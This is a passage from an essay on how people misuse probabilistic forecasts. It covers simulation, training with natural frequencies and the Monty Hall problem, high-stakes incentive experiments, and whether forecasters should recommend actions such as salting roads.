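Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, limit the claim to "kind" experience, which represents the process fairly, as opposed to "wicked" experience, which misleads. A simulator provides kind experience only if its designer has the right model. Hogarth and Soyer (2015), in *Communicating forecasts*, propose that forecasters give decision-makers a simulation to run instead of a description of the distribution. Decision-makers would then have to trust the simulation as much as they now trust the forecast.

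Watching outcomes doesn't help everyone, either. The animated plots in the player game also showed one outcome at a time, but few viewers counted the frames, and their estimates were poor. The simulator may work better because people start with a question and then tally the results.

### Explaining, practising and handling the problem

People who misread a display because they don't know its conventions could be taught them. Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty (2018) tried this with hurricane graphics such as the forecast cone. Their explanation corrected what people said the graphics meant (explicit knowledge) more than the damage people predicted from them (actionable knowledge). Someone can therefore pass a comprehension test on the cone and still expect the storm to grow.

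The effects of training last longer when people learn to change the format themselves. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught some people to use Bayes' rule with percentages and others to turn percentages into natural frequencies. In later tests, the first group had kept its gains only if the researchers paid for performance, while the second had kept them even without payment.

Wilcox (2024) trained people in something similar. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* describes people who know that some evidence is more likely if one explanation is true but don't raise the probability they give that explanation. His example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the player a switch. Most people think switching makes no difference.

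To simulate the problem mentally, the player imagines 300 games in which she picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 100 times. When it is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 about half the time, or 50 games. When it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3 in all 100. So switching wins 100 of the 150 games in which he opens door 3. Wilcox found that this approach also raised the number of correct answers to a new version of the problem, while two better-known explanations of the original did not.

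In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2015), participants who could handle a pack of cards representing the cases did better at Bayesian reasoning without any training, even when the text gave only probabilities. Five experiments ruled out some simple explanations, such as greater engagement.

Some interventions do not work. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) studied a task in which a person draws a ball from an urn to determine her type, puts it back, and then guesses another person's type. Her ball is evidence about what is in the urn. If the urn is equally likely to be two-thirds red or one-third red, drawing a red ball raises the chance that the next person also draws red from 50% to 56%. Many participants reasoned that the chance was unchanged because the ball was back in the urn.

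Fehrler and colleagues tried several interventions, which participants reacted to at the time, but they went on to neglect the information almost as much as before. Asking participants to state their beliefs was the only intervention that helped, and its effect was slight. The participants understood the draw but did not see that it was informative, so a clearer display of the same facts would probably not have helped.

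### Very high stakes

If people discount uncertainty information to save effort, paying them enough should stop it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some earned nothing for correct answers, some earned ordinary laboratory payments, and some could earn a hundred times as much, more than a month's income. The tasks covered four well-known errors: neglecting base rates, letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, failing to think through the consequences of each possible case, and giving the first answer that comes to mind.

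With very high stakes, students took about 40% longer to answer. Their answers improved very little or not at all, and the money did not come close to removing the error on any of the four tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple model in which people weigh the effort of attending to information against its benefit. In Gabaix's model, if the manager's heating losses were a hundred times larger, the weight she gives the forecast would rise from 0.75 to 0.9975. The students' stakes also rose a hundredfold, and they did put in more effort, but apparently on the wrong method or on checking an answer they already believed. Attribute substitution predicts this, because a person who hasn't noticed that she swapped one question for another will work harder on the wrong one.

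A defender of the costly-attention theory can reply that the main effort lies in learning the right method, which nobody can do during an experiment, however much it pays. That reply preserves the theory, but it implies that higher pay won't help people who lack the method. Money also can't help much if people wrongly think their first answer is probably right, because they then see little to gain from more thought.

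Payment may work better when people know how to use the extra effort. In McDowell and Jacobs's analysis, performance pay raised correct answers by 23 percentage points with natural frequencies and 11 with percentages, but this rests on only two studies, which had conflicting results on whether the format makes a difference. Cost clearly affects whether people look for information. In the power-line experiment by Matzen and colleagues, a one-cent charge made people look at far fewer forecasts. Incentives are therefore more promising for getting people to seek information than for getting them to read it correctly.

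### Telling people when to act

Some people understand a probability but don't know how high it must be before they should act. LeClerc's students named an average cutoff of 31% for salting roads, when the right one was 16.7%. On a night with a 25% chance of frost, salting costs $1,000 and not salting costs an average of $1,500, so a student who waits for a 31% chance loses an average of $500.

A forecaster can tell people the cutoff, or go one step further and recommend the action, which saves them the comparison as well.

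The objection to a recommendation is that the forecaster decides for people without knowing their costs. Suppose a city advises all car park managers to salt when the chance of frost is above 10%, and salt costs $1,000 a night. Managers who face different losses from a freeze would act as follows on the four kinds of night.

| Cost of a freeze | Manager's own cutoff | Her best policy | Average extra cost of following the advice |
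|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 33.3% | Never salt | $302 a night |
| $6,000 | 16.7% | Never salt | $104 a night |
| $12,000 | 8.3% | Salt when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 | None |

The advice is perfect for the third manager but leaves the first worse off than if she had seen no forecast. LeClerc's students may have sensed this problem when advice alone failed to help them, although theirs matched the payoffs exactly. People also can't tell that a recommendation doesn't suit them unless the probability appears beside it.

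The case for advice is stronger when there is little time and acting is a similar burden for nearly everyone. A formula doesn't help a family with a tornado approaching, and half an hour in the basement inconveniences most people about equally.

A forecaster can offer something between a bare probability and an instruction by stating how much a freeze would have to cost to justify salting. If the chance of frost is 10.56%, salting is worthwhile if a freeze would cost more than about 9.5 times as much as the salt. At 15.87%, the figure is about 6.3 times. Each of the three managers could use this threshold to choose correctly without judging whether 10% is a lot. She would still need to know what a freeze would cost her, and a manager who has never had one may find that harder to estimate than the chance of frost.
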